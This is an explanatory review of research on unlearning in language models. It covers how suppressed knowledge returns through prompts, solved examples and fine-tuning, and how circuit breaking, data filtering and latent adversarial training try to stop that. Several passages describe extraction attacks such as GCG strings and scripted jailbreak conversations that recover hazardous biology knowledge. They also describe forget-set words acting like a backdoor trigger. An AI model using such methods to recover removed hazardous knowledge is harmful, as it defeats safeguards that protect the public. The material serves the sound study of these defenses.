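In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) made Mistral-7B unlearn Python programming concepts so that it could play a beginner, then had another language model coach it over several turns. Between attempts at a question, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the dialogue, which changed its weights, so this was not in-context relearning. Its accuracy partly recovered, but the experiment can't show how much of the recovery came from the conversation itself.

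### When related text makes the model worse

With RMU, biology in the prompt lowered the scores of both models. Pan and Wang found a much larger effect on MMLU, which mostly covers subjects that RMU was not supposed to affect. The RMU version of Llama scored 55.2 percent on MMLU without added text, about 61 percent after a conversation about sociology, and 22.95 percent after one about biology. That last score was the same whether or not the biology questions had options, so the model was probably answering every MMLU question with the same letter. A biology conversation cut Zephyr's MMLU score from 54 to 25 percent.

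*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares this kind of failure to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A word from the forget set in a harmless question can trigger the disruption the model learned during unlearning, and the answer may be wrong or nonsensical.

This supports the earlier suggestion that solved WMDP questions trigger RMU's disruption before the model reaches the real question. It also means that adding relevant material is a poor way to test an RMU model for knowledge, because a low score may reflect only the disruption. A user who mentions biology early in a conversation may also get worse answers about everything that follows.

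### Does a flat curve mean the knowledge is gone?

Diamant and colleagues report a separate worst-case score called Max-JB, the highest accuracy among three extraction methods. Two are scripted conversations. The third, GCG, uses access to a model's internals to search automatically for a string of tokens to put before the question. Max-JB excludes results from passages, solved questions and the plain question.

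The table gives biology scores in percent. The examples column gives the best result from the three kinds of solved questions, and the last column gives scores on the harmless neighboring questions, asked without examples.

| Model | WMDP, no examples | WMDP, best with examples | WMDP, Max-JB | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 69.1 | 70.9 | – | 100 |
| Llama, RMU | 25.0 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 26 |
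| Llama, ELM | 33.2 | 39.1 | 49.1 | 48 |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5 | 26.5 | 54.2 | 36 |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1 | 24.7 | 60.1 | 29 |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 24.8 | 62.5 | 38 |
| Zephyr, original | 65.9 | 65.0 | – | 98 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7 | 28.6 | 36.4 | 47 |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 28 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3 | 24.7 | 51.7 | 26 |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6 | 26.8 | 41.4 | 67 |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 28.8 | 47.4 | 36 |

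Max-JB can understate the worst case. Ordinary school and college questions brought out slightly more knowledge from the ELM version of Zephyr than any of the three extraction methods, and the plain question did the same for the SimNPO version.

SimNPO on Llama shows most clearly that a flat curve doesn't prove the knowledge was removed. Its ordinary score was almost the same as RMU's, and solved questions did not raise it. But the string that GCG found raised it to 60 percent, compared with 28 percent for RMU. Diamant and colleagues used some of the test questions in their search, but one string can hardly contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so most of the gain must have come from knowledge still in the weights. NPO and OrthoGrad show the same pattern on Llama.

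GCG changes only the prompt, so it also counts as in-context relearning in the strict sense. However, an ordinary user is very unlikely to type a GCG string by chance, and finding one requires access to the weights, which would also let someone fine-tune the model. For a developer who keeps the weights private, the flat response to ordinary examples may therefore be more relevant.

### Resistance or damage?

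RMU resisted relearning best on Llama, but that model had lost much more than hazardous knowledge. Its score on the harmless neighboring questions fell from 100 to 26 percent, about what guessing would give. Its score also fell from 75 to 38 percent on school and college biology, and from 60 to 40 percent on MMLU as a whole.

GPT-5.2 wrote the 100 harmless biology questions, four on each of 25 topics, and only language models checked them. They were supposed to be as hard as WMDP. They are probably much easier, since the original Llama got all of them right but missed a quarter of the school and college questions. If so, a score of 26 percent is a worse sign, because it suggests that the model could hardly answer multiple-choice questions about biology at all.

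Damage alone doesn't explain RMU's resistance. The NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad versions of Llama did nearly as badly on the harmless questions, scoring between 29 and 38 percent, yet GCG still recovered much of their hazardous knowledge. RMU did far less damage to Zephyr, lowering its MMLU score by only one point, and Max-JB was still fairly low at 36 percent, but Zephyr's score on the harmless questions fell by half.

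Pan and Wang found a similar trade-off when they varied the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, for gradient ascent and NPO. Stronger unlearning left less for a prompt to recover, but it also made the models less responsive, until they hardly ever changed an answer, even after learning that it was wrong.

In an extreme case, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*) used gradient ascent on Yi-6B for 100 removal requests in a row, with a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 percent to zero. Five examples from the forget set raised it to 0.01 percent, and rewording the input or adding a standard jailbreak prompt raised it to 0.03 percent. Fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to 78.2 percent.

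The failure of the five examples reveals little about whether the knowledge was erased from the weights or only inaccessible, because the model could no longer use a prompt. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set had also fallen from 65.5 to 6.2 percent, and the model solved none of the grade-school math problems in another test.

Fine-tuning on the forget set might have taught the model the material again. To check how much the choice of text mattered, Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned on unrelated data. Using as much unrelated data as there was in the whole forget set brought accuracy back to 65.7 percent, while a tenth of that amount did almost nothing. A tenth of the forget set brought accuracy to 67.3 percent. The recovery with unrelated data can't have come from relearning the removed text. But much of it may have come from regaining the general ability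 to predict English and code, and the study doesn't include a model never trained on the forget set to show how accurate a model could be with that ability alone.

Forgetting can be classified by whether performance on the retain set also collapses and whether brief fine-tuning restores the forget set. With a learning rate five times higher, fine-tuning on the forget set restored accuracy to only 2.1 percent. This model and the recoverable one both scored zero before fine-tuning, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them.

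Ideally, unlearning would be permanent and leave everything else intact. Xu and colleagues came closest with WAGLE, which restricts unlearning to the most influential weights. In one test, it cut Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy to 27.8 percent, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5 percent. But retain-set accuracy also fell by 14 points, and they did not fine-tune this model on the forget set, which had been the most effective way to restore the other models.

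Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for signs of collapse in the weights themselves. For a collection of texts $C$, they measure how sensitive the model's prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ is to each weight $\theta_i$:

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

They then compare these sensitivities before and after unlearning, with $\theta'$ for the new weights:

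$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C)=\frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)\rVert}\times 100\%$$

A large change on forget-set text with a small change on general text suggests that unlearning at least targeted the right subject. A large change on general text suggests collapse. Both changes were computed for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning on WMDP, and each model was then given the same modest amount of fine-tuning to see how much accuracy returned. Like the recovery of Yi-6B, these results come from fine-tuning, not context.

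| State after unlearning | Methods | Change on forget-set text | Change on general text | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | Three, including Obliviate | Up to 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

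A model that regains nothing may therefore have lost nothing, or it may have collapsed. Fine-tuning recovered 27 points after RMU, so much of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed in this model was still easy to recover. This suggests that RMU resists prompting more by blocking the model's use of the knowledge than by removing it.

The measure is noisy. For gradient ascent, the change on general text was 15.3 percent, with a margin of error of 16.1. An ordinary exam would also have identified the collapsed models, since their general accuracy had dropped sharply. But a low exam score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In Pan and Wang's tests, Llama scored 25 percent on MMLU after gradient ascent, yet got two-thirds of the WMDP questions right once the researchers removed the option it had wrongly chosen. The Yi-6B results also suggest that some collapsed models might have recovered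 with more fine-tuning.

The effect of a method also depends on the model. Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU left Qwen3-32B almost unchanged, affected mainly the removed subject on the Llama models, and on Zephyr changed neighboring subjects at least as much as the one it was meant to remove. ELM's unlearning also broke down on Zephyr after a few school biology questions, but hardly at all on Llama. Testing a method on one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

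## What happens when the prompt contains the answer itself?

A model that never learned about a subject can usually still copy an answer from the prompt, but Peng and colleagues found that unlearned models often can't. They call an unlearned model's ability to correctly use removed knowledge supplied in the prompt "contextual utility". All six unlearning methods they tried reduced it on at least one of two models. After RMU, the smaller model answered almost no questions about the forgotten authors correctly, even when the answer appeared just above the question.

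### The same question with and without the answer

Peng and colleagues ran the experiment on TOFU with two small chat models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They started from models fine-tuned on all the invented authors, then tried to remove 5 percent of the material (ten authors and 200 questions). They trained for 20 passes over the data instead of the benchmark's usual five so that every method had time to converge.

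The model gets each question about the ten authors twice. The direct test gives only the question. The contextual test tells the model to answer from a given context, then supplies TOFU's reference answer word for word, followed by the question. A program that only repeated the context would get nearly every question right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked each answer right or wrong, and a person who marked 120 of the answers agreed with it on 97.5 percent of them.

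The six methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU, UNDIAL and direct preference optimization (DPO). UNDIAL is the relabelling method from Dong and colleagues. DPO trains a model to prefer a refusal such as "I don't know" to the real answer.

One question is how Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti brings his native Kuwait into his French-focused writing. According to the context, he draws on Middle Eastern culture and his childhood in Kuwait City. With that context in the prompt, Gemma answered as follows.

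| Method | Gemma's answer |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Correct, in nearly the same words as the context |
| NPO | Begins with Middle Eastern culture, then invents a "Gulf-Fieber" |
| DPO | A single word, "patrie", which is French for "homeland" |
| Gradient difference | Broken fragments of the context |
| RMU | "denden'denden" and so on |
| Gradient ascent | One character, over and over |

Some answers contradicted the context. One question asked where the invented author Hina Ameen grew up and how that might have influenced her writing. The context puts her childhood in Karachi, but Gemma's answer after unlearning with NPO misspelled her name and put her childhood in Tokyo. Its answer after UNDIAL kept Karachi but attributed part of the influence to her mother's profession, which the context doesn't mention. Peng and colleagues counted both answers as wrong.

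The next table gives the share of questions that the judge marked correct. It includes SimNPO, which was tested later. Model utility is TOFU's combined score for material outside the forget set. The last column estimates how often the model answered a question correctly with the context after missing it without the context. If $d$ and $c$ are the direct and contextual scores, this is $(c-d)/(1-d)$, assuming the context never made a correct answer wrong.

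| Model and method | Question only | With the answer supplied | Model utility | Missed questions rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 77% |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 70% |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Gemma, DPO | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 49% |
| Gemma, gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 90% |
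| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 81% |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 95% |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 5% |

The percentage losses that Peng and colleagues report imply that both original models scored about 0.97 with the answer supplied. UNDIAL did not lower Qwen's score, NPO lowered each model's score by roughly a seventh, and RMU lowered both scores to nearly zero. On Gemma, NPO, RMU and UNDIAL had similar effects when the forget set was 1 or 10 percent of the data.

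General damage can't explain RMU's result, because the RMU version of Gemma had the highest model utility in the table. It failed mostly on the removed subject. But gradient ascent destroyed nearly all of Gemma's utility, so its failure on these questions reveals little.

Lack of knowledge can't explain RMU's failures either, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer from supplied passages. Unlearning must have added a separate obstacle, so RMU is a clear counterexample to Shumailov and colleagues' claim about imperfect unlearning. RMU also makes removal easy to notice, because if a model produces gibberish when asked about one author but not another, users can tell which one the developer removed.

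### Why the penalty follows the text into the prompt

Peng and colleagues think the penalty on the forget set, which is meant to stop the model from producing certain answers, also affects how the model handles the same words when it reads them in a prompt. The extent of this effect should depend on what the method penalizes.

For RMU, the problem follows almost directly from the loss, which pushes the activations for forget-set text toward one fixed vector. On TOFU, that text includes the reference answers. The contextual prompt contains the same answers, so when the model reads "Kuwait City" there, the activations for those words are likely to move toward the vector again. The vector is the same for every word, so the closer the activations get to it, the less information they carry about which word was there. Later layers collect information from earlier positions in the prompt, and they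 get little from these positions that they could use to copy the answer.

Gradient ascent and NPO penalize the probability of the answer given the question alone. Their losses don't directly constrain its probability when the prompt also contains a context. A model could in principle learn to suppress the answer only when the prompt lacks it, but standard training on TOFU doesn't reward that distinction, because neither the forget set nor the retain set contains questions with a context.

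A simple model of a one-word answer shows how this can hurt reading without being visible on direct questions. Let $b$ be the log-odds that a never-trained model would produce the right word from the question alone. Let $e$ be the boost from seeing the word in the context, and $s$ any suppression that unlearning adds beyond removing the knowledge:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+e-s$$

Suppose $b=-7$ and $e=10$. A never-trained model has $s=0$, so it produces the word less than 0.1 percent of the time without the context and 95 percent of the time with it. If unlearning adds suppression of $s=6$, the model still produces the word less than 0.1 percent of the time without the context, but only 5 percent of the time with it. The difference between the two models is therefore clear on the contextual test but barely detectable on the direct test.

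Methods differ in how large $s$ can become. Gradient ascent sets no limit, NPO's penalty fades as the answer becomes less likely, and UNDIAL stops suppressing the answer once the model reaches a fixed target. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that UNDIAL's new targets guide the model toward other behavior instead of only penalizing the old answers.

UNDIAL's results on TOFU support this less strongly than they seem to, because the models also forgot less under UNDIAL. Without context, Qwen and Gemma both still answered almost 40 percent of the questions correctly, more than a model trained only on the retain set. Some of UNDIAL's correct answers in the contextual test may therefore have come from memory. By the estimate in the last column of the table, context corrected more missed answers after UNDIAL than after NPO on Qwen, but fewer on Gemma.

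A second dataset, PISTOL, which asks about sales contracts between linked companies, provides better evidence. Peng and colleagues made Gemma forget the contracts between one pair of companies, then repeated the experiment with another pair. After UNDIAL, the direct scores were 0.10 and 0.00, so memory could hardly have helped, yet the contextual scores were 0.95 and 0.90. The contextual scores were 0.65 and 0.75 after NPO, and 0.25 and 0.00 after RMU. All the scores are multiples of 0.05, which suggests only about 20 questions per pair. The UNDIAL models would then have answered 37 of 40 questions correctly and the NPO models 28, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

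### Evidence from stray words

The explanation is still a conjecture. Peng and colleagues base it on the form of the losses and the pattern of scores, and they leave further theoretical analysis to future work. Other experiments have tested part of the explanation by putting a single word from the forget set into a harmless question.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a virus name that is common in WMDP's forget set. The right option was still there, and the change generally made the questions slightly easier for the original Zephyr-7B. After RMU, the same change lowered accuracy by about 28 points, to nearly the level of guessing. So the presence of a forgotten term can stop an RMU model from using other information in the prompt.

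*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* used the same substitution and varied $c$, the length of RMU's target vector. If corrupted activations cause the failure, a longer vector should do more harm, and accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as $c$ rose. The paper also gives a theoretical account. Suppose that a forget-set word shifts the activations by small random noise with variance $\eta$. The change in the model's output, $\Delta$, is then approximately

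$$\Delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\ \eta\,J^\top J)$$

where $J$ measures how sensitive the output is to the activations. A larger disturbance makes the output more erratic, though the effect also depends on the particular question.

This theory fits a prompt with one stray forgotten word better than a prompt that is mostly forgotten text. It assumes that the noise is small, which is unlikely when most of the prompt is forgotten text. It also assumes that the noise has no preferred direction, but RMU deliberately pushes activations in one direction.

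The same study also ranked the methods in the opposite order from Peng and colleagues. One forget-set word reduced Zephyr's accuracy by an average of 23.3 percent after RMU and two of its variants, but by 43.3 percent after six versions of NPO, SimNPO and DPO. The amount of forgotten text may explain part of the reversal. One answer option with a forget-set word leaves most of the question unaffected for an RMU model, whereas the context in the TOFU test consists almost entirely of text that RMU trained the model to scramble.

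The training data probably matters too. On TOFU, NPO lowers the probability of particular answers to particular questions. On WMDP, it is applied to whole documents about a subject, so the words in those documents may trigger a broader failure. Nobody has separated these two explanations, and neither ranking should be assumed to hold generally.

Asking about a forgotten subject can also disrupt a model's answer about a retained one. Thaker and colleagues put two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model trained only on the retain set invented an answer to the first and got the second right. After unlearning with a method based on DPO, the model often refused to answer either question, although it usually answered the retained question well on its own. With gradient ascent, results for retained authors were nearly the same whether the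 questions were asked alone or paired, but the scores were lower to begin with.

Another possible mechanism is that the model pays too little attention to the relevant words. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* identified the words in a prompt that had supported the correct answer before unlearning. Models tended to lose focus on those words when they forgot the answer, but usually kept using them when they retained it. The difference was smaller on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. A model that overlooks key words in a question might do the same with a supplied passage, but this study doesn't establish that.

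### When a search tool supplies the answer

Unlearned models often do better when a search tool supplies the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with RWKU's questions about public figures. Their results differed greatly between two types of question, which the overall scores don't show.

| Model, with tools | Ordinary questions | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.8 | 62.5 |
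| NPO | 78.3 | 48.2 |
| DPO | 74.8 | 60.7 |
| Refusal training | 41.7 | 73.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8 | 37.4 |

On ordinary questions, the NPO model did almost as well as the original. Tools barely helped the models unlearned with refusal training or gradient ascent, which had scored 35.9 and 38.1 without them. But the refusal-trained model beat the original at filling in blanks. It had probably learned to decline questions, and it may not have treated a sentence with a blank as a question.

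These scores reflect more than contextual utility. The models had to decide whether to use the tools, so a model could score low because it never searched rather than because it failed to read what it found. The people were also famous, so some correct answers probably came from memory. Still, NPO's result on ordinary questions suggests that the losses on TOFU don't occur in every setting.

### A third term in the loss

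If the trouble is that training never shows the model a question with a context, an obvious remedy is to add some. Peng and colleagues extend the usual loss with a context term, weighted by $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}}(\theta)$$

The new term compares the unlearned model $\pi_\theta$ with the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on each forget-set question $q$, together with a context $c$ that contains the answer:

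$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(q,c)\in F}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid q,c)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$. For possible next tokens $v$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that, with the context in the prompt, the original model gives "Karachi" a probability of 90 percent and some other word 10 percent, while the unlearned model gives them 10 and 90 percent. The divergence is then about 1.76. If the unlearned model moves to 50 percent for each, the divergence falls to 0.51. Because the formula weights each word by the unlearned model's probability, the penalty is heaviest for words that are likely under the unlearned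 model but very unlikely under the original, such as "Tokyo".

The forget term still lowers the model's performance when the prompt contains only the question. The context term applies only when the prompt also supplies the answer, so the model can learn to treat the two cases differently. The targets come from the original model because the aim is to restore its ability to use a context, not to improve on it. A developer can compute those targets once before training, so the extra computation is modest.

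Peng and colleagues added the term to NPO, RMU and UNDIAL. The table gives the resulting scores, with the change from ordinary unlearning in parentheses.

| Model and method | Question only | With the answer supplied | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.25 (+0.06) | 0.98 (+0.17) | 0.57 (0.00) |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.01 (+0.01) | 0.99 (+0.99) | 0.57 (−0.03) |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.38 (−0.01) | 0.98 (+0.16) | 0.55 (+0.01) |
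| Qwen, NPO | 0.20 (+0.06) | 0.95 (+0.11) | 0.61 (+0.01) |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.01 (+0.01) | 0.97 (+0.92) | 0.57 (−0.02) |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.39 (+0.01) | 0.98 (+0.01) | 0.61 (+0.01) |

RMU improved the most. Its accuracy when the prompt supplied the answer rose from near zero to nearly perfect, while direct recall stayed at 0.01. The term also raised the contextual score for other methods on Gemma, from 0.56 to 0.86 for DPO and from zero to about 0.95 for gradient difference.

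NPO's improvement came with weaker forgetting. Its direct score rose by 0.06 on both models, which is 12 more correct answers out of 200 and the largest increase Peng and colleagues allowed when they chose $\lambda$ from six values. They acknowledge the trade-off and suggest that developers who need strict removal may prefer to give up some contextual utility. The new term may be the cause, because it trains the model on prompts and responses that contain the removed answers. This could strengthen the link between question and answer that the forget term is meant to break.

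The context term repairs the RMU model's behavior only when the prompt includes a context. Without one, the model doesn't resemble a model that never learned about the authors. Asked for Al-Kuwaiti's full name, it produced strings such as "Author Kuwait author author Middle", whereas a model that had never learned about the authors would normally invent a plausible name.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* proposes a remedy that requires no contexts. It adds random noise to the training target, the original model's activations on retain-set text, to make the unlearned model less sensitive to disturbance. On the harmless questions with a stray forget-set word, which are an easier case than a passage full of forgotten text, this restored on average 66 percent of the accuracy lost by the RMU-type methods and 52 percent of that lost by the others.

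### Does the remedy work on other contexts?

The near-perfect scores on TOFU partly reflect training on the test data. The context term uses the forget-set questions with their reference answers as context, and the contextual test reuses these question-answer pairs, so a model could do well by learning those 200 cases. Contexts in other forms better test whether the model has regained a general ability to use text about the authors.

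Peng and colleagues first tried this with one question, which asked for Al-Kuwaiti's full name. They gave Gemma the answer in its original wording, then in a paraphrase, then as separate given, middle and family names that the model had to put together. In all three cases, Gemma produced gibberish after ordinary RMU and the right name after RMU with the context term. This result is encouraging but covers only one author.

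A larger test used longer, noisier contexts, in which GPT-4o-mini turned each reference answer into a paragraph, sometimes adding invented details. One paragraph describes Ameen's work on sediments and a book about the Earth's layers, and the model has to infer that her genre is geology. In a separate test, the prompt paired the correct statement with one or more false ones from TOFU's set of wrong answers. The table gives Gemma's scores before and after adding the context term.

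| Method | Noisy paragraph | One false statement | Five false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.750 → 0.850 | 0.575 → 0.650 | 0.575 → 0.620 |
| RMU | 0.010 → 0.605 | 0.005 → 0.650 | 0.005 → 0.345 |
| UNDIAL | 0.695 → 0.865 | 0.600 → 0.845 | 0.595 → 0.815 |

With noisy paragraphs, the context term still helped all three methods, but RMU scored well below the 0.99 it had reached with the exact answers. Some paragraphs may not have contained enough information, and there is no score for the original model to show how many. That can't fully explain RMU's result, since NPO and UNDIAL did much better with the same kind of context. Both also scored higher without context, but after adjusting for this with the same estimate as before, context let them answer about 80 percent of the questions they had missed, compared with 59 percent for RMU. What RMU's model learned from the context term therefore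 seems to depend partly on the exact form of the training contexts.

The tests with false statements are harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the context term helps a model pick out the correct information. But the test questions are about invented authors, and a model that had truly forgotten those authors would have no factual basis for preferring one statement to another. Choosing at random among six statements would score about 0.17, whereas UNDIAL with the context term scored 0.815.

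The wording or order of the statements may have revealed the right answers, but the models may also have retained them from training. UNDIAL retained the most on direct questions and scored highest here. The context term also trains a model to imitate the original, which could answer correctly. A high score on this test could therefore indicate incomplete removal. Giving the same prompts to a model never trained on the ten authors would show how much the wording and order contribute.

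On PISTOL, the context term raised contextual scores to 1.00 for every method and both pairs of companies, except for RMU on one pair, where the score rose from zero to 0.80. Direct scores changed by no more than one question in 20. Word overlap can be misleading on PISTOL. After NPO, the model got none of the direct questions about one pair right, yet its ROUGE-L score was 0.79, presumably because these answers share most of their wording across contracts.

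All of these contexts were short, from a sentence to a paragraph, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues did not test long documents, several documents at once or long conversations. If a user pasted in a chapter of a removed book, the model would have to find the relevant facts among thousands of words of forgotten text. RMU's drop from 0.99 to 0.605 on a single noisy paragraph suggests this could be much harder.

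## Can removal be made to hold against supplied text?

When the removed subject is dangerous, a developer may want the model to be unable to use an answer given in the prompt, which is the failure Peng and colleagues set out to repair. O'Brien and colleagues tested two ways of achieving this. Models trained on data that left out the subject could still understand supplied text about it well, but circuit breaking, applied after training, mostly prevented this.

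### Reading about a subject the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the training data. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched each document for about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside the sensitive part of biology. The stricter filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms. The milder filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it kept such documents if a small classifier labeled them harmless. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

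The open-book test uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Claude was told to write questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. The model being tested gets only the question in the closed-book version. In the open-book version it also gets the abstract, as if a search tool had returned only the right page.

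O'Brien and colleagues give the scores only as a bar chart, which shows that the filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them. They think the unfiltered model kept a small lead because it could combine the abstract with what it already knew. The filtered models knew so little that almost all of their success must have come from reading the abstracts, as expected from the ununlearning argument.

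After circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, the filtered models mostly failed to give the right answer even with the abstract in the prompt. The researchers did not run the open-book test on abstracts from harmless parts of biology, so it is unclear whether the models became worse at reading about biology in general.

### How circuit breaking interferes with reading

Circuit breaking starts from a finished model and two collections of text, one on the unwanted subject and one of ordinary material. O'Brien and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, small matrices that modify a layer's existing weights, at six of the model's layers. On ordinary text, training keeps the activations where they were. On unwanted text, it turns them until they are at right angles to the original ones. In simplified form, the loss is

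$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=a\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x),h_0(x))\big)+b\,\lVert h_\theta(z)-h_0(z)\rVert$$

Here $x$ is unwanted text, $z$ is ordinary text, $h_0$ gives the original activations and $h_\theta$ the new ones, and $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the terms. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations for a word were $(3,4)$, either $(4,-3)$ or $(-8,6)$ would bring the first term to zero. The term stops changing the activations once it reaches zero, a limit that gradient ascent lacks.

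The model's later layers learned to use the original activations. When the activations change direction, those layers can no longer extract the information they need, including an answer stated in the text.

Filtering can't have this effect because it only removes documents. The model can still find an answer in a passage, and it hasn't been trained to treat one subject differently from another. Circuit breaking trains the model to react to text about the subject, and a passage in the prompt can trigger that reaction just as a training document did. RMU ruined supplied answers on TOFU in much the same way, but it pushes activations for all forget-set text towards one fixed vector, while circuit breaking lets them move in any direction at right angles to the old one.

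The abstracts came from WMDP's forget set. The circuit breakers were probably trained on the same papers, and if so, the test text closely resembled what the models had learned to scramble. A newspaper article about the same research might trigger the protection less strongly. Nobody seems to have measured how well the protection works outside scientific prose.

### Training against changes in the activations

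Latent adversarial training is meant to make a safeguard hold in situations that its developers didn't foresee. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* treats the model as two parts. The first, $f_\theta$, turns a text $x$ into activations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns the activations into an output. At each step, a search procedure looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the model produce the unwanted output $\tilde y$:

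$$\delta^\star=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired output $y$ in spite of that change:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^\star),\,y\big)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is needed because a large enough change could make almost any model produce almost anything. When O'Brien and colleagues combined this with circuit breaking, the search took four steps each time and changed activations at the same six layers.

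Supplied text changes a model's activations. A summary of Harry Potter at the top of a prompt affects how the model processes everything after it, which may push the model back towards the original story. A developer can't write every possible summary in advance, but training the model to withstand the most damaging small changes to its activations might protect against many of them.

The 2024 study tested this on Harry Potter. It started from a contrastive version of Eldan and Russinovich's method, which trains the model towards the generic text and away from the real books. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and Familiarity scores when the prompt includes a summary or a passage from the books.

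| Model | With a summary | With a passage | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.575 | 0.705 | 46.7% |
| "Who's Harry Potter" method | 0.071 | 0.037 | 46.3% |
| Contrastive version | 0.116 | 0.032 | 45.6% |
| Contrastive version with latent adversarial training | 0.039 | 0.028 | 43.9% |

With a summary in the prompt, latent adversarial training cut the contrastive version's score by two-thirds, or roughly eight fewer top-grade completions per hundred. The reduction was 45 percent when compared with the ordinary method, which had done better than the contrastive version on this test. With passages in the prompt, the difference was 0.004, well within the margin of error. Latent adversarial training also lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

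The Familiarity score may count repeating names from the summary as recall, so a lower score could mean either that the model remembered less or that it had become less likely to repeat those names. A developer trying to keep a model from discussing a dangerous subject would welcome either change. But reluctance to repeat names from supplied text would be a defect for someone who wants to discuss a pasted chapter. The study didn't test whether the model could still answer questions about supplied text.

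These safeguards are weaker once the weights are public. Circuit breaking failed after a little further training, even on harmless text, but the filtered models still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one after much longer training on it. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Filtering may also be less durable in other kinds of model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found it effective and selective in models trained on proteins, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

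### Solved examples, and what the safeguards cost

O'Brien and colleagues also ran the test three times with 16 solved questions in the prompt, none of them from the test. Filtered models resisted the examples better than the unfiltered model, but not as well as models with circuit breaking. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking were robust to the examples. These scores also appear only in charts.

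Circuit breaking's advantage doesn't mean that it removed more knowledge. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that published the models with the study, lists exact scores for most of them without supplied text on the page for one model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The filtered rows below are for the milder filter. The robust and cloze columns are the two stricter versions of WMDP biology, on which guessing gives 25 percent. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which is hard without reading the whole passage.

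| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 45.8 |
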